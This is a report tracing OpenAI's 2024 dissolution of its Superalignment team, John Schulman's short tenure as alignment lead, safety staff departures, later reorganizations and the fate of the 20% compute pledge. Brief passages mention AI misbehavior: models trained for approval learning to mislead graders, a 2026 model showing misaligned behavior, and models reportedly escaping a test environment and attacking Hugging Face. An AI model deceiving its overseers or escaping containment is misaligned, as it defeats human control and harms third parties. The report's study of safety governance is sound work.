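# OpenAI's May 2024 claim that Superalignment work would continue under John Schulman

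## What OpenAI said when it dissolved the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024, it worked on how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, a problem the company thought it might face within the decade. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company broke up the team. It told reporters that the members and their work would move into its other research groups, and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, would become the scientific lead for alignment.

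### What the team was for

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2023, a standard technique for chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. The technique works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. They might not be able to do so with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human.

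In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that the team was needed because existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" and OpenAI had no way to steer a superintelligent system. They were unsure how fast the technology would advance, so they chose superintelligence as a harder target than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

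Their plan was for OpenAI to first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do alignment research at about human level. OpenAI would then give it vast amounts of compute, the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run AI models. The interviewer in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarized the plan as building one trustworthy researcher and using it to solve the rest.

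That left the matter of aligning the automated researcher itself, for which Leike and Sutskever set out three stages:

- **Training.** The team would develop scalable oversight, meaning methods, often using AI helpers, for supervising work that people cannot easily check themselves. It would also study generalization, or how a model carries lessons from tasks people can supervise over to tasks they cannot.
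- **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behavior in the trained model, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
- **Stress testing.** Researchers would train misaligned models on purpose and check whether their own methods caught the worst cases.

In December 2023, the team published early experiments in which it trained a stronger AI model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

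OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and said it would count them as solved only if the evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community. It also pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over those four years. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team got far less, around 1 to 2%.

Leike and Sutskever described the team's work as an addition to OpenAI's efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. By that definition, making a chatbot safer does not count as continuing Superalignment work. They called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported a remark by Leike that most of OpenAI's previous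 alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI therefore had no separate alignment group of the old size to fall back on when it dissolved Superalignment.

### The events of May 14 to 18

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had sat on the board that fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days he publicly regretted it, and Altman returned. Kahn (2024), Fortune's AI editor, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the Superalignment team, Sutskever took no part in directing it after that. If they were right, Leike had been running the team alone for about six months by May 2024.

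On Tuesday, May 14, OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's exit by publishing a message from Altman to the staff. Altman praised Sutskever and named Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, as the new chief scientist. Altman did not mention the Superalignment team or say who would run it. Sutskever left on good terms, at least in public, and posted that he was confident the company could make AGI "both safe and beneficial."

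Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, Moon (2024) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*. His only explanation at that point was the post "I resigned," which Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates to May 15. Early word outside the company was that the team would get a new leader rather than be dissolved. A running forum timeline, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, opened by saying that Schulman, "it seems," would now lead Superalignment.

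Leike explained the resignation on Friday, May 17, in a long thread on X. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quoted Leike as having disagreed with the leadership over "core priorities" for quite some time, until reaching a "breaking point." Leike wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring, robustness to attack, alignment and effects on society among the neglected subjects. Leike said the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute," which made the research increasingly hard to do. Most headlines took up Leike's broader claim that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike closed by urging the employees who stayed to change the culture themselves.

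Bloomberg, Wired and others reported the dissolution the same day. Altman first replied to Leike in a short post, in which he conceded that "we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post. When a reporter asked OpenAI's press office about Leike's allegations, it referred the reporter to Altman's short post, according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*.

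Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted the longer reply on Saturday, May 18, and signed it for himself and Sam Altman (full text in Brockman, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*). They thanked Leike and defended the company's record, saying it had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities, laid foundations for releasing models safely, and recognized that its safety work had to rise with the stakes of each new model. They accepted that meeting their own safety standard might delay releases. They named scalable oversight as a hard problem still to solve and wrote, "We will keep doing safety research targeting different timescales."

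That sentence comes closest to a signed promise that long-range work would continue. Altman and Brockman did not name the Superalignment team, Schulman or the 20% pledge, or address Leike's complaint about compute. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted the reply as a preference for testing real products over anticipating a hypothetical super-AI. Kahn read it similarly. Their interpretation fits the reply's emphasis on a "very tight feedback loop" and "empirical understanding," but it overlooks the mention of scalable oversight, which was clearly a Superalignment topic.

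### The wording of the claim

Neither OpenAI's May 14 announcement nor the May 18 reply mentions the dissolution. The claim that the work would continue reached the public through reporters, who mostly paraphrased it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) contains the central sentence of the claim. The full Bloomberg story, reprinted by Daily Maverick as *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit*, adds Schulman's appointment. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) gives the timing. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported a slightly different version, in which the company was redistributing the team's work.

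| Part of the claim | Wording as published | Where | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff move to other groups | OpenAI is "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" | Bloomberg Law | Former members stay at OpenAI and do alignment research in their new groups |
| The move is already under way | The change began "weeks ago" | Axios | Reassignments before May 14 |
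| Schulman leads | "scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work going forward" | Daily Maverick | Schulman sets research priorities and stays long enough to matter |
| The work goes on | The team's work is "being redistributed across the company" | Axios | New research on supervising systems that people cannot check |

The first and last rows describe different things, though they are easy to confuse. Bloomberg wrote of integrating "the group," which means people, while Axios wrote of the work. OpenAI could keep employing every former member and still drop the research if their new managers gave them other things to do, or it could lose most of them and continue the research with new hires.

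The most doubtful part of OpenAI's account is that it began integrating the team "weeks ago". Kahn reported that OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them only after Leike had resigned. Kahn misdates the resignation to Friday, the day of Leike's thread, when it came earlier in the week. Still, a company that had been integrating a team for weeks would hardly have needed to tell its members after their leaders had left. A person familiar with the matter did tell Bloomberg that Pavel Izmailov, a researcher OpenAI had since dismissed, was off the team before he left the company, which fits the earlier date, but one transfer is weak evidence. Some people may have begun to move before the formal decision, which would make "weeks ago" accurate but flattering to the company.

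News outlets also described the scope of Schulman's new job differently. Bloomberg said it covered alignment. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, described it as research on the risks of more powerful models, and Engadget extended it to all of OpenAI's future safety efforts. Bloomberg's narrower description is the safest one to hold the company to, because Bloomberg got the statement directly from OpenAI and because other safety groups continued their work. These included the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had created in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI did not explain whether the title "scientific lead" came with authority over staff or compute, or how Schulman would divide time between this and other duties. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, held the post only until August, then joined the rival company Anthropic (Fortune, 2024).

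None of these reports contains a promise about how many people would work on superintelligence alignment, what budget or share of compute they would have, which of the 2023 research lines they would pursue, or when OpenAI would report on progress. OpenAI neither renewed nor withdrew the 20% pledge and the four-year goal. In July 2023 it had named a target, a date and a quantity of resources, so an outsider could in principle have checked whether it fell short. The May 2024 commitment is much harder to fail. A handful of researchers publishing an occasional paper on scalable oversight would literally satisfy it, though few people who had taken the 2023 announcement seriously would call that continuity.

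### Integration or a dedicated team

On May 21, in an update for the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, OpenAI argued for spreading safety work through the company. OpenAI (2024) wrote that this work "has always happened across OpenAI," that it builds safety measures into development from the outset, and that its investment "will only increase over time." Google had made a similar argument a month earlier in *Building for our AI future*, where it explained that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled."

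Researchers who work beside the people training a model can see its failures early and change the training directly, instead of writing a paper and hoping that another group adopts it. Google, however, described moving teams rather than dissolving them. Being close to the models is a good reason to move a group of specialists but a weaker reason to disband it.

Critics of such reorganizations argued the opposite. As Axios summarized their case at the time, a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a say in the company's decisions. For example, Kahn's sources believed that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute, and that his departure left the team without such an advocate. But Superalignment had its own name, a co-founder at its head and a public pledge behind it, and it still ran short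 of compute. This suggests that a separate team is not enough for this kind of research, though it may be necessary.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, judged OpenAI more harshly. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he argued that a company that had described its own product as an existential threat ten months earlier could not responsibly disband the team working on that threat, whatever it had learned since. He considered the innocent explanation that the work had become obsolete and the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, were clinging to relevance. He rejected it because both were gifted engineers who could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, so he saw their departures as a warning. The argument is stronger for Leike, who resigned in open protest, than for Sutskever, who had just declared confidence in OpenAI's safety.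 Salib treated the end of the team as the end of the effort and did not discuss the company's statement that the work would continue elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement is about whether aligning a superintelligence is a separate research problem or an extension of the work on today's models. If it is an extension, people working on post-training, which means fine-tuning a model's behavior after its initial training, are already making progress on it, and spreading the specialists among them does little harm. The alignment research that OpenAI described in its May 21 update was largely work on today's models, including practical alignment, post-training, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards). But OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team on the view that current techniques would fail for systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it neither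 retracted that view nor explained who would now have the time and compute to act on it.

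## Schulman's eleven weeks in charge and the loss of staff

John Schulman's appointment to lead OpenAI's alignment work after Superalignment became public on May 17, 2024. He resigned 80 days later, on August 5, announcing that he was moving to Anthropic. Three weeks after that, a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left.

### Why Schulman

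Schulman joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015, shortly after a doctorate at Berkeley on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding it for good results. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024), he later played a key role in building ChatGPT and co-led the post-training team. Futurism wrote that he was already in charge of alignment for products like ChatGPT when OpenAI promoted him.

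That background can count in his favor, because reinforcement learning from human feedback is itself an alignment technique and Schulman helped run the team that applied it to OpenAI's models. His appointment therefore fitted the argument for keeping safety research close to the models. An OpenAI spokesperson made roughly this case to CIO Dive on May 28, 2024, saying that coordinating the work within research, instead of running it as a separate effort, would be "more effective for long-term safety research." On May 17, reporters had relayed only that OpenAI was integrating the group. The later statement is a clearer commitment because it mentions long-term research.

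But the same spokesperson called the job an "expanded role," which suggests that Schulman took on alignment in addition to post-training. He apparently still felt responsible for post-training in August, when he assured colleagues in his farewell note that it was "in good hands," as quoted in CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'*. Leike had led a team devoted to aligning superintelligence, while Schulman, as far as OpenAI described the arrangement, got a title without such a team. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* therefore made the two jobs sound more alike than they were when it reported that Schulman would take over Leike's role.

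### His views on AGI and safety

Two days before the announcement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview with Schulman, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman gave it as head of post-training, but it is the best available record of how the new head of alignment thought about the subject.

Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the following year. Schulman did not expect that, but said "it could be two or three years instead." The Decoder reported that he believed AGI would be possible within two to three years, which is firmer than what he said. When asked separately for a median estimate of when AI would replace him in his own job, he answered, "Maybe five years." One theory at the time was that OpenAI had cut back the Superalignment team because it had come to see the danger as exaggerated. The Decoder still had good reason to cite Schulman's remarks against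 this theory, since they showed that the person OpenAI put in charge of alignment did not think AGI was remote.

Schulman said that if AGI came early, OpenAI might slow down training and deployment, hold off on training an even smarter model, or isolate the system more carefully. He thought the larger AI developers would have to agree on limits, since otherwise each would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead. When Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for during such a pause, Schulman replied, "I don't have a good answer to that." He hoped to avoid the situation by releasing a series of models, each only a little more capable than the last, with safety improving at the same pace. For a sudden jump in ability, he suggested testing the model under conditions more likely than real use to make it fail, and monitoring it closely after release.

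Schulman's differences with the team he was about to replace are clearest in his remarks on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He said the method "does feel very safe," because a model trained this way has no goal beyond writing something people will approve of. He acknowledged that a model carrying out long tasks with tools might do "wacky things" along the way, and that an open-ended instruction such as "make money" could lead to harmful behavior. But he found it hard to see why a model would seek power in order to write a simple app.

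Leike and Sutskever had started from a different worry, that people would become unable to judge a model's answers. Schulman's argument about the model's motives does not address this, because a model trained for approval can learn to mislead the people grading it without having hostile aims. Later in the interview he said that current methods "might not be completely sufficient" for higher-stakes uses, but unlike the Superalignment team, he did not treat this as the central problem.

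In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) treated the interview as a kind of unplanned job application. He thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was "far less confused about this fact" than most people in similar positions. Mowshowitz agreed with Leike that post-training methods would stop working on much more capable systems, and he criticized Schulman for assuming that progress would be gradual. He still called Schulman the best realistic choice, partly because a co-founder could be taken seriously inside the company and fight for resources. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had lost that kind of standing when it lost Sutskever.

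### What he did in the job

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on May 28 to advise it on critical safety and security decisions. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. OpenAI (2024) listed Schulman, as "Head of Alignment Science," among the committee's five staff members, along with the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards.

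The committee reviewed how OpenAI handled safety and security, whereas the Superalignment team had done research. Schulman's seat on the committee therefore gave him a voice in company policy but no means of continuing the team's experiments. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) is misleading in presenting the committee as a new team with the same task as the one Altman had just dismantled. Morris also noted that Altman's place at the head of the committee might draw scrutiny after Leike's criticism.

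Schulman resigned 69 days into the committee's review. OpenAI published the results on September 16 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), with recommendations on governance, security, transparency, work with outside organizations and a common safety framework for model launches, but none on superintelligence research. The board also turned the committee into an independent oversight body with the power to delay a model's release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI named four members, none from its own staff, so the next head of alignment would not inherit Schulman's seat.

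Little else about his time in the role is on record. News reports on his appointment and departure do not mention a research project he began, anyone he hired or any decision he made about compute. The Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, predates his appointment, since Patel had already read it when they discussed it at length in their interview. Schulman may well have done a good deal internally, and eleven weeks is a short time to start research and publish anything. But besides the committee, there is almost no public evidence that the work continued under him.

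### The resignation note

Schulman posted his note to colleagues on X on the evening of Monday, August 5, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*, though several other outlets date it to the following day. He wrote that he was leaving to deepen his focus on alignment and to return to hands-on technical work. He said he had chosen Anthropic so that he could work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in."

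Schulman denied that he was leaving OpenAI "due to lack of support for alignment research" and wrote that the company's leaders "have been very committed to investing in this area." Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quoted the passage in full.

This is evidence in OpenAI's favor, though it is hard to say how much. Schulman had seen the company's decisions on alignment from the inside, and he could have left the subject out. Kahn had reported in May that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing their vested equity. After the terms became public, Altman said that the company had never enforced them and was changing its exit paperwork. What Schulman signed is not public. Such an agreement might explain someone's silence, but it would not require anyone to praise the company. Still, people who leave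 a company they helped found, and where their friends still work, have ordinary reasons to be generous.

Schulman's wording is also compatible with Leike's account. Leaders can be "committed to investing" in alignment without having assigned much compute to it, and Schulman gave no figures. He may have been thinking of a wider field than Leike was, including the alignment of ChatGPT. The two were describing different periods, so Leike could have been right about the months before May and Schulman about the months after.

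His reasons for leaving are awkward for OpenAI, and his denial only partly offsets that. He was the company's head of alignment and wanted to do hands-on alignment work, yet he was leaving. His wish to return to technical work explains why he would give up a management job, but he could presumably have done that without changing employers. By his account, the people at Anthropic drew him there. One of them was Leike, who had moved there in May to lead a team on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research," as Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) quoted him. That is very nearly the Superalignment agenda. Schulman did not say that he would join Leike's team, and CRN could not find out what his position would be.

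Altman replied on X, thanking Schulman and calling him "a brilliant researcher, a deep thinker about product and society." The reply, as CRN quoted it, mentioned neither alignment nor a successor. OpenAI had other departures to deal with that week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that Brockman had begun a sabbatical planned to last until the end of the year, that Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product, had also left, and that only three of the eleven founders remained.

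### From Anthropic to Thinking Machines

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. The company said only that he had decided to "pursue new opportunities," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*. He praised the research environment and his colleagues there, and wrote that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling." Goldman (2025) reported on February 6, in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, that this was a new, still unnamed company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His reasons for the move and his role at the new company were unclear.

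Schulman left Anthropic, which he had chosen for its alignment researchers, almost as quickly as he had left the alignment post at OpenAI, and joined a start-up that had not yet announced what it would make. This makes his departure from OpenAI much harder to interpret. If he had stayed at Anthropic and published alignment research for years, that departure would look like a judgment on where such research was possible. He may just have been looking for the right job. His choice to work for Murati also counts against any theory that he left OpenAI in silent protest over compute, since according to Kahn she had taken part in the decisions to turn down the Superalignment team's requests for more of it. None of this shows that his stated interest in alignment was insincere.

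His start-up became Thinking Machines, and he was its chief scientist by 2026. That July, his name was first on the public list of signatories to a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. He had told Patel in 2024 that such coordination would probably be needed, so his view on this seems to have stayed the same across three employers.

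### How many safety staff left

The best-known figure for OpenAI's staff losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. He told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, meaning ways to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman's article, published on August 26, named eight who had left: Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Sutskever and Leike had left before them.

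Goldman did not report how Kokotajlo got his numbers. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier, though he still had friends there working on AGI safety, and he did not say whom he counted in the group or when it had numbered 30. He said people had left steadily throughout 2024, so some of the 14 or so departures came before OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. His estimate therefore does not show how many people left after that decision or because of it.

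It is also easy to confuse his 30 with the roughly 25 people Kahn counted on the Superalignment team in May. Published headcounts from the period cover different groups:

| Headcount | Group | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | Superalignment team | Late 2023 | *OpenAI Exodus*, a 2024 blog post citing an interview with Leike |
| About 25 | Superalignment members remaining when OpenAI dissolved the team | Mid-May 2024 | Kahn |
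| About 30, down to about 16 | AGI safety staff across the company | Unstated starting point to August 2024 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |

The groups must overlap a good deal, but subtracting 16 from 25 does not show how many Superalignment members left, because Kokotajlo's losses include Schulman, who came from post-training. The totals do not quite match either. Kahn's 25, the two leaders and the "at least six" safety researchers from other teams who had left by May add up to more than 30, so either Kokotajlo was using a narrower definition of AGI safety or one of the figures is imprecise.

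OpenAI did not confirm or dispute the estimate, or give a count of its own. In a statement that Goldman added the next day, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on capable and safe AI and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. If OpenAI had kept most of its AGI safety researchers, it could easily have said so, which makes a loss of roughly this size more believable.

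Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products. He suspected that many shared his view that the company was close to AGI and unready for it, and he described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research on its risks. But he said he could not speak for all of them, and Schulman had publicly given a different reason for leaving. A copy of the 2026 signatory list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has Kirchner, Markov and Leike at Anthropic, a competitor, but does not include their reasons for leaving OpenAI.

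Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects. This is better evidence that part of the work continued than any of OpenAI's own statements that summer, because Kokotajlo was one of the company's sharpest critics. He did not say how many people had moved or what they were working on.

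## Where responsibility and computing power went

After Schulman resigned in August 2024, the researchers who had moved from Superalignment to other teams still needed someone to set priorities and get them computing power.

### Who led alignment after Schulman

By July 2026, Mia Glaese was OpenAI's head of alignment and a vice president of research. In a Wired article about a reorganization that month, Maxwell Zeff described Glaese as already holding both jobs. Zeff did not say when Glaese had started or who, if anyone, had led alignment in between. The article therefore leaves open whether OpenAI quickly appointed someone internally or left the post empty for a year, which would suggest that it had stopped caring about the post.

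Part of the work had a different manager, Johannes Heidecke, who took over OpenAI's safety systems group in 2024 after Lilian Weng left to help found Thinking Machines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* listed model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities among his responsibilities. This division fits OpenAI's statement that it was redistributing the work. It also left outsiders, who could once have asked Leike about progress on superintelligence, with no obvious person to ask.

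OpenAI did have specialist alignment teams. One job listing, *Researcher, Alignment*, is for an Alignment team in San Francisco that develops methods for making AI follow human intent, including in adversarial and high-stakes situations. Another, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, is for a group whose name resembles Schulman's 2024 title, Head of Alignment Science. That group studies how to train models to understand what users want, act on it within safety limits, check what they did and report their own limitations honestly. Its members publish research and build promising techniques into the models OpenAI releases.

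The existence of these teams rules out the bleakest account, in which OpenAI broke up Superalignment and was left with nobody working on alignment full time. But both listings are undated, so they do not show when OpenAI formed the teams. The company also wrote that the Alignment team focuses on "risks that we can quantify." That differs from the 2023 program, for which Leike and Sutskever had asked for people and chips to work on a system that did not exist yet and whose danger nobody could reliably quantify. A phrase in a recruitment notice is weak evidence of a change in priorities, though it resembles the preference for "empirical understanding" in Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike.

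### The Mission Alignment team

Another group, the Mission Alignment team, is often described as Superalignment's heir. On September 25, 2024, about seven weeks after Schulman resigned, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead the new team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist." The Next Web calls the team "Superalignment's successor" and dates its end to February 2026.

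That description is wrong. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. "Alignment" in the team's name apparently referred to the company and its mission, whereas the Superalignment team had studied the behavior of AI models. The name and timing make it easy to mistake Mission Alignment for Superalignment's successor, and so to conclude wrongly that OpenAI rebuilt Superalignment in September 2024 and shut it down again in early 2026.

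The Next Web also counted the AGI Readiness team as part of a "pattern of disbandments." That team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI has reorganized often, but of these three teams, only Superalignment was assigned to find technical methods to control superintelligence, so the end of the other two is weak evidence of whether that research continued. Achiam's exit is a more substantial loss. Zeff reported that he told colleagues in July 2026 he was leaving after nine years of safety research at the company.

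### Safety moves under research

Heidecke announced his departure in the same week as Achiam. His departure followed a reorganization in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the company's safety teams under Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

Chen explained the change in a memo that Zeff obtained. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had cut the time between releases, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In a statement to Wired, Chen added that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that week and had acknowledged that the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior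 compared with its predecessors.

Chen's argument sounds like the one OpenAI made in May 2024, and the company used the word "integrate" both times. But in 2024 OpenAI spread one team's members among many groups, whereas in 2026 it gathered several teams under one executive. Chen blamed the coordination problems on the pace of development, but scattering safety work across the company cannot have made coordination easier.

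The reasons also differ. In 2024 a spokesperson told CIO Dive that integration would be better for long-term safety research, while Chen's published remarks were about training schedules and launches. A safety team with a say in launches can do a lot to make the next model safer. But the Superalignment team was working on a problem that might need years of experiments that lead to no product, and such work benefits from the merger only if Glaese reserves staff and compute for it.

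Critics cited by The Next Web objected that a safety team inside the research organization has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product. This objection is serious for the people who test models before release, but it applies less to alignment researchers, because Glaese was already a vice president of research when the reorganization began. Alignment researchers are more likely to lose some of their leader's attention. Like Schulman in 2024, Glaese took on an "expanded role," covering both long-range alignment and the safety of models about to ship.

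### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, according to a summary in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called this streamlining ahead of a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The timing was awkward because weeks earlier OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

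OpenAI rejected the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. She also pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

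The two accounts therefore mostly agree on who does what, but disagree about whether several subject leaders under one manager still make up a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team could see the whole picture any longer, and OpenAI in effect answered that Jain could. The company had given a similar answer for Superalignment in May 2024, with Schulman as the person who would coordinate the work, and that arrangement lasted eleven weeks.

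Preparedness assesses what models can do, so what happened to it has no direct bearing on research into controlling them. A brief item in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* is more relevant. It cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were also going through a "messy reorganization" that summer, and notes that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at the company, had left in July.

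### How OpenAI turned down requests for compute

Leike gave few details in his complaint about compute, and Kahn supplied many of the missing ones. OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request what the company called "flex" compute. A half-dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its budget never came close to 20% and that the leadership routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, relayed the refusals. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish its weak-to-strong experiments.

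Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five said access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. One said the team had had problems from the start. If the shortage came from Sutskever's part in that fight, a new head of alignment on better terms with the leadership might have ended it. If it dated from the team's start in July 2023, OpenAI had probably never arranged to deliver the computing power it had promised, and a change of leader would not have helped much. Both accounts may be partly right, since access could have been poor from the start and then become worse.

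All of these sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The New Yorker's 2026 figure of 1 to 2% is consistent with their accounts. Tech Brew, which relayed the figure, added that the team got this compute on the oldest hardware. Old chips do less computation per hour than new ones, so a share counted in chips would overstate the team's computing power.

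### What 20% could mean

The pledge was for "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first, with nearly all of the compute left until the end.

The table below compares the readings in a common unit, where 100 is all the work that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do in one year. The last column shows how much the team should have received in the ten months before OpenAI dissolved it, assuming steady use within each year.

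| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | About 17 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | About 4 |
| Left to the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | Less than 1 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, OpenAI would use a fifth of its chips for superintelligence alignment for four years. Under the other two, it would allocate a fixed amount of computation over those four years, totaling a quarter as much.

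If the New Yorker's 1 to 2% is a share of the July 2023 compute, then by May 2024 the team had received less than half of what it was due under the even split, and at most about an eighth of what it was due under the generous reading. But if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute at the end, it was on or ahead of schedule when it dissolved the team. Kahn's source mentioned 1 or 2% a year only as a hypothetical, so the match with the later figure does not show that OpenAI ever had such a plan.

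A reasonable argument for waiting is that experiments on supervising very capable models are more informative once such models exist, and newer chips do more work for the money. But saving 17 of the 20 points for the last year before OpenAI's own deadline would have left researchers little time to learn from their largest experiments and try again. It would also have required a team to use the compute, and OpenAI kept the Superalignment team for only ten months.

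### A fixed amount in a growing company

Under every interpretation, the pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. The difference became very large because OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled every year. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the company's own figures for the electrical power its computing uses: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025.

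A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts. If OpenAI had set that much aside and never added to it, its share of the total would have fallen as follows:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Share taken by a fixed 0.04 gigawatts | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| The same share, allowing for better chips | 20% | 5% | About 1% |

The bottom row uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, including hardware improvements. The chips set aside in 2023 would use as much electricity as before but make up a shrinking share of the company's computation.

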